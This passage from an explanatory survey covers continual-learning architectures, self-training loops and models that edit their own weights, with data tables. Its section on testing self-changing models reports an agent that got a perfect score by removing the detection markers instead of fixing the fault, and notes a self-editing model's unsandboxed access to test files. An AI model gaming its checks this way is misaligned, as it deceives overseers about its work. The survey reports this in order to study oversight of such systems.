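Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ,

where ℓ is the squared error between the value and the memory's output for the key. The paper calls the gradient ∇ℓ "surprise", because it is large when the memory's output is far from the right value. The step size θₜ controls how strongly a surprise changes the memory, ηₜ controls how much of the previous change carries over, and αₜ controls forgetting. With η = 0.5, half of the change that a token caused happens again at the next token, a quarter at the one after, and so on, so a surprising token ends up with about twice its initial effect. With α = 0.01, 37% of a memory is left after 100 tokens if nothing renews it.

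Titans combines this memory with attention over recent text and a set of learned entries, called "persistent memory", that don't change while the model is in use. Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS* argues that earlier recurrent designs lose too much because they compress a long text into a fixed size. The memory in Titans also has a fixed size, but it is a deep network, which can represent more complicated associations than a single matrix.

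The results were hard for others to check. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, so its researchers built their own version and tested those choices. A rebuilt model can show whether the general idea works, but it can't confirm the original figures without the exact design behind them.

### Training on the text as it comes in

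Tandon and colleagues trained their model on its real task, predicting the next token, instead of on matching keys to values. The model reads 1,000 tokens, computes its loss on them, takes a gradient step and reads the next 1,000 with the changed weights. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. The updates change only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Each of these layers is paired with a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training.

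An ordinary model gains little from this because its weights were trained to predict well as they are, rather than to learn quickly. Tandon and colleagues therefore changed the original training as well. They let the model update itself on each training text, measured its losses along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce those losses. This requires taking gradients through the updates, which are themselves gradient steps. In a small model without attention, updating from the new starting weights made predictions almost as good as those of a model with full attention, while updating from ordinary starting weights helped only slightly.

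The largest TTT-E2E model had 3 billion weights and was trained on 164 billion tokens. It predicted the text of books slightly better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it ran 2.7 times as fast. Two recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell further behind as the texts got longer.

But the model was very poor at exact recall. In one test, it had to find a pass key hidden somewhere in a long text:

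| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention | Attention to the last 8,000 only | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 7% | 6% |

The last 8,000 tokens are half of a 16,000-token text and a sixteenth of a 128,000-token one. TTT-E2E therefore found the key about as often as the key was among the tokens it could attend to, so its trained weights seem to have contributed nothing.

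The weights probably learned something more general, such as the subject and style of a book. Most of the advantage over full attention came early in the text, and the updates improved predictions even when attention covered the whole text. Neither result would make sense if the main benefit were remembering distant passages. Tandon and colleagues compare this to a student who has forgotten the first word of a lecture but kept the intuition gained from the lecture.

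### Reasoning about text that is gone

Good predictions don't show whether a model can reason with what it has stored. Lee and colleagues separated reasoning from storage by varying the amount of reasoning required while keeping the amount of information the same. Their small model read four 24-bit strings and lost each one from its context before reading the next. It then had to work out what the first bit of each string would be after a fixed rule had rewritten the whole string several times. Each bit's new value depends on its neighbours, so 32 rewrites take a long chain of steps, but the strings are the same length as for a single rewrite.

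The model, which combined attention with matrix memories, became less accurate as the number of rewrites grew. At 32 rewrites it gave exactly correct answers only about 10% of the time, close to guessing. Lee and colleagues then had it run over each string more than once before the string left the context, updating the memory on every pass. Two passes raised accuracy to about 20%, and three or four raised it above 30%. The researchers call these extra passes sleep, because the model takes in no new input during them.

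They also fine-tuned two existing models on long arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant detail. The models had to answer without writing any steps, after much of the problem had left the context:

| Model | Passes over the text | Problems with six operations | Problems with eight operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro (1.4 billion weights) | 1 | 41.9% | 21.0% |
| Ouro | 4 | 61.5% | 27.2% |
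| Jet-Nemotron (2 billion weights) | 1 | 74.2% | 35.1% |
| Jet-Nemotron | 6 | 81.2% | 38.8% |

This is good evidence that such a memory can store both facts and the results of reasoning, provided the network does enough computation when it writes to memory. Extra passes also raised Ouro's accuracy on two-operation problems from 59.6% to 90.5% with a shorter attention span of 512 tokens. These problems need little reasoning, so most of that gain probably came from better storage. Training compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

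### Parts that change at different rates

In an ordinary transformer, the contents of attention change with every token, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. *Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, proposes a model called Hope that has memories in between. Its feed-forward blocks form a chain, and each block has its own update interval. A block with an interval of C tokens stays fixed until C tokens have passed, then changes to

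θ′ = θ − Σ ηₜ∇L(θ; xₜ),

where the sum covers those C tokens and L is the loss.

Suppose three blocks update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. By the end of a 10,000-token text, the first has updated ten times, the second twice and the third once. An unusual sentence of 20 tokens makes up 2% of the text used for one update of the first block, but only 0.2% of the text used for the third block's update. The third block therefore mostly learns patterns that recur.

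Hope's fastest memory is a version of Titans that can also modify its own update rule. This changes part of U in the formula (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e), but only in ways the original training made possible.

Charts in The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* compare models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Hope averaged about 58% on benchmarks of language modelling and common-sense reasoning, Titans about 57% and a transformer about 52%. These results are better evidence of how Hope performs as a general language model than of how it learns over months of use.

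Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) announced the work in *Introducing Nested Learning*, saying the approach aims to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The conclusion of *Nested Learning* more cautiously describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compressing information into a network of limited capacity. Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, also thinks the results don't resolve the problem. Slow updates can preserve a memory for longer, but they don't increase the network's capacity.

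### Moving knowledge into slower weights

The next step was to add room. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, let slower blocks gain new weights while the model takes in no new text. A version of their paper has been public since September 2025, and Lee and colleagues chose their similar title without knowing of it. Before a fast block changes and loses some of what it knew, the system goes through these steps:

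1. It computes the block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It activates a small set of unused weights in the next slower block.
3. It trains only these new weights, so that the model with the pending update gives the same answers as the model without it.
4. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier rounds had added to the fast block.

No outside text is available during step 3, so the older version of the model writes the training examples. The newer version learns to match the older version's probabilities and also gets a reward for continuing the older version's sentences in a similar way.

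In practice, the unused weights are in the network from the start and stay switched off until needed. If one block changes every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, the slower one receives ten new sets of weights before it passes its knowledge on. The slowest block has no slower block to pass its knowledge to, so its spare weights must eventually run out.

A second stage, which the researchers call dreaming, trains the model on examples it generated about the new material. The system brings in randomly chosen parts of the network to make the examples more varied. It then keeps the examples with the largest gradients, plus some random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. Examples that improve a copy's score on a task earn a reward, which teaches the model to write more like them. This stage builds on SEAL, the method from the previous section in which a model writes its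 own training material.

The full system did best at learning facts. After training on single passages, it answered 48.9% of questions without seeing the text, compared with 46.7% for SEAL and 31.9% for the untrained model. Without dreaming, it answered only 35.7%, so most of the improvement came from the self-generated examples. After training on 200 passages together, it scored 46.2%, compared with 43.2% for SEAL. That test had 974 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, so its lead over SEAL is suggestive but far from certain.

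The evidence on reasoning is weaker. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on three sets of competition maths problems:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 73.8% | 68.1% | 42.4% |
| GRPO | 76.4% | 68.1% | 44.9% |
| Self-distillation | 76.6% | 67.4% | 45.1% |
| Sleep, first stage only | 79.2% | 69.0% | 46.1% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a 2.8-point lead over GRPO is less than one problem. The score was still 78.2% without the extra weights, so they contributed little. Removing the reward for imitating the older model cut the score to 76.8%. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from a better training method, which makes it weak evidence on whether lasting memory improves reasoning.

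A model with 1 billion weights scored 80% on visual puzzles, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. The test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had left out tasks that models can't solve in the usual set-up. Both percentages are consistent with 40 attempts, five per puzzle, which would make the lead three attempts.

A test with two languages comes closer to the original aim. The researchers gave models material on Manchu and then on Kalamang, neither of which they had seen in training. An ordinary model that relied on its context lost most of its gains when it had to learn both in turn. Hope with three rounds of consolidation translated almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model forget at least one of them.

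Behrouz and colleagues also report almost perfect scores for Hope on BABILong, which hides facts in up to ten million tokens of text. They fine-tuned Hope for the test, which may explain why its result differs so much from TTT-E2E's failure to find a pass key. Fine-tuning can teach a model which sentences to store and which to ignore. The large models in the comparison, including GPT-4, were not fine-tuned for the test, so their lower scores don't show that Hope has a better memory in general.

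Google Research described the work to a wider audience in October 2026 in a post titled *The sleep framework*. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* notes that the post describes a fixed architecture with training rules that people define, correcting some readers' belief that a model could now make itself smarter. It adds that the post doesn't say how much computation a sleep cycle takes or give any plans for deployment, and that nobody outside the team has replicated the results.

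Anthropic uses the word "dreaming" for a different process, in which the model revises its notes between sessions while its weights stay frozen. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes an example from the game Pokémon Red. A Claude model had noted that a building was east of a mountain when it was to the west, so when the model left the building, it assumed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the same ledge three times and walked back to the previous town. The model found the mistake when it compared its notes with the full log, and with the corrected note it reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

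### Memories that outlast one input

Most of these designs have no persistent memory as tested, even though they train while they run:

| Design | Does the memory outlast one input? | Work by outside groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training layers | No | Others have extended them and used them as a baseline |
| Titans | No | *Titans Revisited* rebuilt it |
| TTT-E2E | No, the weights return to their starting values | None known |
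| Repeated passes (Lee and colleagues) | No, the memory starts at zero for each problem | None known |
| Hope | Its slower blocks can | None known |
| Sleep (Behrouz and colleagues) | Yes | None known |

Software could save the changed weights after a session and load them for the next one. For a TTT-E2E model with 760 million weights, this would mean storing 88 million changed weights for each user or project, or about 176 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The memory might not remain useful over many sessions, because training prepared it for one text at a time.

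A smaller, lasting memory is possible if it stays outside the main network. Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026), in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, train a short list of vectors after each maths problem and save it. For a model with 8 billion weights, the list contains about 80,000 numbers, or 0.001% as many. When a similar problem comes up, the system puts the closest saved list before the question. Some lists make answers worse, so the model also answers without one, and a separate checker picks between the two answers if they differ. The researchers report clearly better results on competition maths with this method than when the model rereads its old solutions.

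Large models already use the simplest of these memories. Lee and colleagues write that models combining attention with a fixed-size memory are now common at the frontier, and Tandon and colleagues give as examples Kimi Linear, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Nemotron-H, which uses Mamba 2. These layers reduce the computation needed for long contexts but don't carry anything over to the next session. No frontier model is known to use TTT-E2E, Titans, Hope or the sleep framework, but companies rarely publish the designs of their best models, so this is weak evidence about what they are trying.

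Companies may also hesitate over models that keep learning, even if they score well on benchmarks. Goodhart says businesses trust current AI partly because its weights are static, so what worked yesterday should work today. A model whose weights kept changing could behave differently for different users, and a developer that had tested the original would need a way to test all the versions that developed from it.

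## Whether a model can produce its own lessons

Most of the training methods described so far rely on people to supply expert answers, new documents, problems with known solutions or similar material. A self-improving system would have to produce much of this material itself. Generating text is easy, and Khurram Javed argued that the difficulty is judging which text would help a model.

### Training on the attempts that pass

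An early version of the basic loop appeared in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022):

1. The model attempts every problem in a training set and writes out its reasoning.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and discards the attempts that got it wrong.
3. For the problems it missed, the model sees the right answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the reasoning that survived, then use the result for the next round.

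Without the third step, the model would never train on the problems it can't yet solve. With this loop, a model with 6 billion weights did about as well on common-sense questions as a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is around thirty times larger. But the questions had five options, so a random guess would be right one time in five, and a lucky guess could add unsound reasoning to the training data. People also wrote the problems and answers.

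GRPO, described earlier, extends this idea by also learning from failed attempts. In both methods, the new information comes from checking the attempts, because the model could already produce the text.

### How good the checker has to be

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 30% are right. One checker passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Another passes half of each, which is no better than chance.

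| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Kept by the first checker | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| Kept by the second checker | 150 | 350 | 30% |

The general rule is

odds after checking = odds before × (pass rate for right answers / pass rate for wrong answers),

where the odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The first checker multiplies the odds by 4.5 and the second multiplies them by 1, so training on the second checker's choices shouldn't make the model any more accurate. A checker that prefers confident mistakes to hesitant correct answers would multiply the odds by less than 1, and the model would get worse.

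If training made the model reproduce the mix of answers that the first checker kept, the next round would start at 66% accuracy and end at 90%, and a third would reach about 97%. This assumes that the checker's errors are independent from round to round, but real checkers tend to miss the same things. Suppose the 20% of wrong answers that pass the checker all contain the same kind of mistake, which it never detects. The model trains on no other wrong answers, so in the second round all its wrong answers contain that mistake. The checker passes every one, and accuracy stays at 66% however many rounds follow.

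The loop works best where checking an answer is much more reliable than producing one. To find the factors of 8,051, someone might have to try 23 prime numbers, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. Software tests and formal proofs offer similar checks, though a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a video will hold an audience's attention.

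A model can also check itself by answering a question many times and treating its most common answer as correct. This helps if its wrong answers vary. But if 30% of its attempts are right and 35% make the same mistake, it will treat the mistake as correct, and training on that answer will make the mistake more common.

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning with random rewards raised a maths model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned that from them. Instead, training amplified useful behaviour the model already had. A higher score after self-training is therefore weak evidence that a model taught itself something, unless training with random rewards produces a smaller gain.

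### Problems the model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also removed human-written problems. One model invents tasks about short Python programs and then solves them. Each task is to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. The software checks the answers by running the programs, so it doesn't need a person or an answer key.

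The model could easily invent trivial tasks, or impossible ones. To prevent this, the researchers had it attempt each new task several times and set the reward for inventing it to

1 − average success rate,

or zero if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. A task that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. As the model improves, old tasks become less rewarding and it has to invent harder ones. This addresses the need for problems of the right difficulty, which limits ordinary reinforcement learning.

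A coding model with 7 billion weights gained about ten points on average across tests of maths and programming. It improved at maths even though it had practised only on code. A version with 3 billion weights gained less, and one with 14 billion gained more. These models had already trained on enormous amounts of human text, and people had written the Python interpreter used to check their answers. The method shows that a model can keep learning without problems written by people when a program can run its answers, but most of what people learn at work can't be checked this way.

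### Notes written for training

SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), uses questions to check whether a model has understood a new document, since a document doesn't come with a program that can do this. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* compares the method to a student making study sheets.

The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of statements that follow from the passage. Given "The bridge opened in 1932 and carried trains until 1958", it might write that the bridge carried trains for 26 years and that no trains crossed it in 1960. These statements present the same facts in several ways. Software then fine-tunes an adapter on the statements, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

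A second loop teaches the model to write better notes, called self-edits. The model proposes several self-edits for a passage, and the software tries each one, then trains the model on those that led to better answers (The Brighter Side of News, *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*). A self-edit can also choose training settings, such as the step size, so SEAL lets the model adjust part of its own update procedure within limits set by people.

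Before any update, a model with 7 billion weights answered about 33% of the questions correctly, and training on the passage itself barely helped. According to Kazinform's *How MIT’s new AI framework could rethink machine learning*, SEAL raised the score to 47%, slightly higher than training on notes from the more powerful GPT-4.1 did. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is the best evidence for the method, because the model had learned to write notes that suited its own training. On the eight visual puzzles from the previous section, SEAL scored about four times as high with reinforcement learning as without it.

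People wrote the questions used to judge which notes were good. Once trained, the model can write notes for a passage that has no questions. Nothing then checks whether those notes are accurate, so a false inference would go into the weights along with the true ones.

A model trained with SEAL also forgets earlier material, so the method works well for learning one document but not yet for learning a long series of them. When the researchers applied one self-edit after another, performance on earlier passages fell. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) quotes their warning that a model that modifies itself may overwrite valuable information unless something protects it. Wang and colleagues' longer test, described earlier, supports this warning. For facts that change often, SEAL's researchers suggest external storage. Kazinform reports that they would have a model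 collect data during the day and update itself at set intervals.

### What happens without a check

Training a model on its own output without any check can make it worse, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose one sentence in a hundred mentions badgers, and a new model trains on 100 sentences sampled from that text. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions badgers. If none does, the new model never mentions badgers, and no later model trained only on its output can bring them back. Common words survive such sampling, so each generation is less varied than the last.

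In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval building with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

The main reply is that nobody has to throw the original data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two policies for a simple statistical model, linear regression. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's. If each also keeps all the earlier data, the error is

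1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first generation's, which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error is ten times as large under the first policy and 1.55 times as large under the second. Experiments with language models gave a similar picture, with replacement making models worse and accumulation largely preventing it.

The second reply is that a good checker adds information in every round, and the collapse experiments had no such checker. But even with a checker, training on correct answers can make a model lose a rare way of solving a problem in favor of a common one, even though both work. This may partly explain the loss of pass@k that Yue and colleagues found in reinforcement learning.

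Developers don't agree on how much model-written text to use. Microsoft AI (2026) keeps text generated by language models out of the first stage of training for its MAI-Thinking-1 and tries to remove AI-written content from the data it collects. It still uses reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the model learns from its own attempts. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that a model given a fixed amount of human text can generate extra data that improve its own basic training, without copying from a stronger model trained to follow instructions. So collapse looks avoidable, but avoiding it depends largely on a fixed store of human text and a supply of checks.

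### An agent that rewrites its own code

A system can also improve by changing its software without changing its weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an older theoretical design, would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was useful. Such proofs are infeasible for almost all real programs, so the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead.

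It starts with a simple programming agent, made up of a frozen language model and code that lets it read and edit files. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. A model studies records of the agent's failures and proposes an improvement, and the agent makes the change in its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit programs.

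The first agent solved 20% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On a test that uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes were fairly ordinary. One let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, and another had it produce several solutions and choose the best. Many of the gains carried over when the researchers swapped in a different language model.

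This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement given at the start, at least in a small way. The agent that fixes bugs also edits its own code, so a better agent can make better edits. When the researchers kept the program that makes the edits fixed, the results were worse, which suggests this feedback mattered. But people had chosen the tests and the rule for picking agents, the language model never changed, and one run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. An agent that scores 50% after 80 rounds might also be close to the limit of what better file-handling can do for its model.

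### Editing weights without training

Changing a network's weights this way is harder because nobody can read them like code. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), for example, models could write strategies for three miniature Atari games as Python programs before they could write them directly as the weights of small networks.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (MIT, 2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B. This small model often got stuck repeating itself, and 93% of its answers to a set of maths problems reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra could run Python and test the model on problems, but couldn't use gradients. It found a direction in the model's internal values that was connected with the repetition, then changed 131,072 weights in two layers. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share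 of answers reaching the limit fell to about a third. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* notes that the researchers published full logs so others could check the work.

The edit has a simple form,

W′ = W − c·uuᵀW,

where W is part of a weight matrix, u is a direction of length 1, and c sets the strength. Suppose the layer's output is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0). With c = 0.05, the output becomes (2.85, 4), so the edit slightly weakens whatever lies along u. Astra used c = 6, which gives (−15, 4). It reversed the signal and made it five times as strong.

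Syed's results suggest that the edit mostly let the model use an ability it already had. With its written reasoning turned off, the unedited model solves 41.0% of the same problems. Syed also took correct answers that the model had written in that mode, rewrote them in the format it uses for reasoning, and trained the model on them, which is the basic loop from *STaR*. About two minutes of training on fifty examples raised accuracy from 15.4% to roughly 40% at a limit of 4,096 tokens, but Syed concludes that such edits add little reasoning ability.

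At the full limit, the model finished and got the right answer 52.1% of the time with Astra's edit, compared with 45.7% with Syed's. Combining Astra's edit with a larger edit of Syed's at half strength raised this to 62.2%. That is well above the model's score without written reasoning, so Astra's edit may have improved the reasoning itself as well as helping the model finish.

The method seems to work only on faults located in one place. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (iXBT, a Russian site, 2026) reports that it didn't significantly improve maths on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, because the model's ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested the ability to read and edit weights more broadly, with 42 tasks. Current models could read small networks and write working control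 programs as weights, but couldn't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reports more success with narrow tasks. Editing models measured how a few examples in the prompt changed a weaker model's internal values, then wrote that change into the weaker model's weights. The weaker model could then do the task without the examples, about as well as after fine-tuning. This is one way to make in-context learning last, but performance dropped when the wording of the task changed, and some runs never finished.

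*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit to a network's weights may come from search rather than understanding. Search may be enough for self-improvement, but without understanding why a change works, a model can't predict what else it will affect.

### A model that edits itself

Astra is far more capable than the model it edited. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 19 November 2026), Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edited itself. In each session the model saw its graded answers to practice maths problems, could read and change its weights in Python, and had 20 chances to run itself and test an edit. The software stopped it from computing gradients. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested the edit on reserved problems and let the model decide whether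 to go ahead.

The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. The researchers tested the other three edits on 490 problems that no session had seen, with eight answers to each:

| Session | What the model changed | Gain in the check before submission | Accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | Nothing | | 57.2% |
| 1 | One setting, in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 57.8% |
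| 2 | One direction, in the last layer | 6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 8 | The same setting as session 1, by a smaller amount, in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 63.8% |

Fan and colleagues chose the test in advance and reported all eight sessions, so the 6.6-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The setting in session 8 belongs to the recurrent layers. The model's explanation is that raising it makes their memory fade faster, which keeps long reasoning from getting stuck.

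As with the MIT edit, the gain seems to come from the model finishing more of its answers. The share that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, and accuracy divided by the share that finished is about 86% both before and after the edit. The newly finished problems may have been harder than average, so this doesn't rule out better reasoning, but it isn't evidence of it either. Given Syed's experiment, a few minutes of ordinary training on the model's own answers might have done as much.

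The paper reports that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell, but the gains didn't build on one another. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The three edits could have come in six orders, and accuracy would have risen each time in only one of them. The check before submission wouldn't have guaranteed the rise either. Session 2 did much better in that check than session 8, so a system that kept the edit with the best check result would have kept session 2's edit, even though session 8's was better.

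Fan and colleagues also claim that this ability appears as models get larger. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit and wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion model's edits left it unable to solve anything in its own tests, and it withdrew them. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't have shown the damage.

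However, each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, with slow tests that allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer. In its session with that limit, the 27-billion-parameter model also failed to find an edit worth keeping. It succeeded only in later sessions, where a limit of 4,096 tokens let it run more experiments. The smaller models had no sessions with the lower limit.

A repair test gives a fairer comparison. The researchers made a copy of each model and overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, after which the copy could not solve any of the test problems. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy. The three smaller models failed. The largest found a matrix whose biggest weight was 1,397 times its typical one, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged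 model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%. A weight this extreme is easier to find than a gap in mathematical knowledge, but the model did find the cause and partly repair the damage without seeing the original weights.

None of this is yet recursive self-improvement as defined here, because a model that finishes more maths problems may be no better at editing weights. The next experiment to run is to start a session from the session 8 weights, let the improved model do the editing, and see whether it finds more improvements than the original model does.

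### Testing a model that keeps changing

If a model edits itself after release, the developer's test results no longer describe the version in use. The 9-billion-parameter model's edit would be easy to catch because the edited model couldn't answer anything. Smaller side effects are harder to find. After Syed's largest edit, which used only maths, the model solved 29.3% of 164 programming problems with its reasoning turned off, down from 34.1%. With so few problems, that difference could easily be chance, so the test can't show whether the edit did harm.

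Detecting rare faults takes even larger tests. Fan and colleagues' check before submission used 512 answers. If an edit caused a serious fault in one answer out of 1,000, a check of that size would miss it 60% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it at least once would take about 3,000 answers, and a model that edited itself every night would need more than a million a year. Even then, a program that grades maths wouldn't detect that the model had become more willing to help with a dangerous request.

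The system must also be unable to change the test. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers asked it to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. The software detected such claims using markers in the agents' output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, without fixing the problem. In Fan and colleagues' early sessions, nothing stopped the model's code from reading the experiment software's files. The researchers had to check all 573 pieces of code to confirm that none had opened the test problems, and they isolated the later sessions.

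Fan and colleagues point out that edits like these are easy to inspect and undo, because each is a short program that changes named parts of the network. Session 8's edit, for example, adds 0.5 to one setting in 48 layers. But developers can only learn which answers an edit changes by running the model. Fan and colleagues therefore ask that developers evaluate every version a model makes of itself, for safety as well as for the task, and that a person confirm it before use. If a model changed every night, someone would have to approve 365 versions a year, mostly by reading test reports. Rarer updates, which Dorovatas and colleagues propose for other reasons, would leave more time to examine each version, but the model would take longer to learn from its mistakes.

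## How fast such systems could improve compared with people

A claim that AI will or won't improve at a human pace could be about three things: how much a system gains from a given amount of experience, how much it gains per day of use, or how much each generation of models improves on the last.

A system can be much slower than people by one of these measures and much faster by another. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying any human games, was far stronger than any human player after three days of playing against itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the three days in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) as evidence that machines can overtake people quickly. Measured in games instead of days, the same program learned slowly. By DeepMind's count it played 4.9 million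 games in that time, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

### Words heard and words read

Several studies suggest that by the age of five, children process grammar much as adults do. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, estimate that a child has heard about 50 million words by then. A language model trains on one to twenty trillion tokens, or very roughly 0.75 to 15 trillion words, which is 15,000 to 300,000 times as many. That ratio overstates the gap, because the model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from the same text. A fairer test would be to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and compare the two on grammar alone.

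The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, does roughly this. Its main categories limit the training text to 10 million or 100 million words. One of its tests has 67,000 pairs of sentences like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score about 90%.

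Models do much worse on some rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, giving "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Moving the first "is" gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on child-sized amounts of text tend to follow the order of the words instead of the structure of the sentence. On one test of how questions form, the models barely beat guessing, and increasing the training text from 10 million words to 50 million didn't help.

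Wilcox (2025) is more positive and concludes from the first BabyLM round that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. The two views are easier to reconcile if the robust generalisations are mostly about common constructions.

The models also reread their text, usually several times. The organisers at first set no limit on this, arguing that people can return to sentences they remember. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this comparison. The 2025 rules capped total reading at ten times the word limit (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

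No entry in the 100-million-word category that year matched the overall score of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning design. In the 10-million-word category, the best entry averaged 42.3 across all the tests, compared with 37.4 for the best version of GPT-BERT. The 2026 round keeps both word limits and adds a category for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

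The organisers of the 2025 round considered testing the models with prompts alone, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't learn reliably from their context. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the attention patterns needed for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 40 to 75 times what a five-year-old has heard. A model of the current kind therefore seems to need far more text than a person does before it can learn quickly from a few examples.

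### What evolution may have supplied

Amodei's explanation for the gap, that evolution did part of a person's training, resembles an older argument in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule most of them out. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results don't prove him right, but don't refute him either, since no model without such constraints has matched people after training on a child-sized amount of text.

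Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet includes a simple rule that shows what inherited knowledge can do. After M heads and N tails, a learner that uses Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

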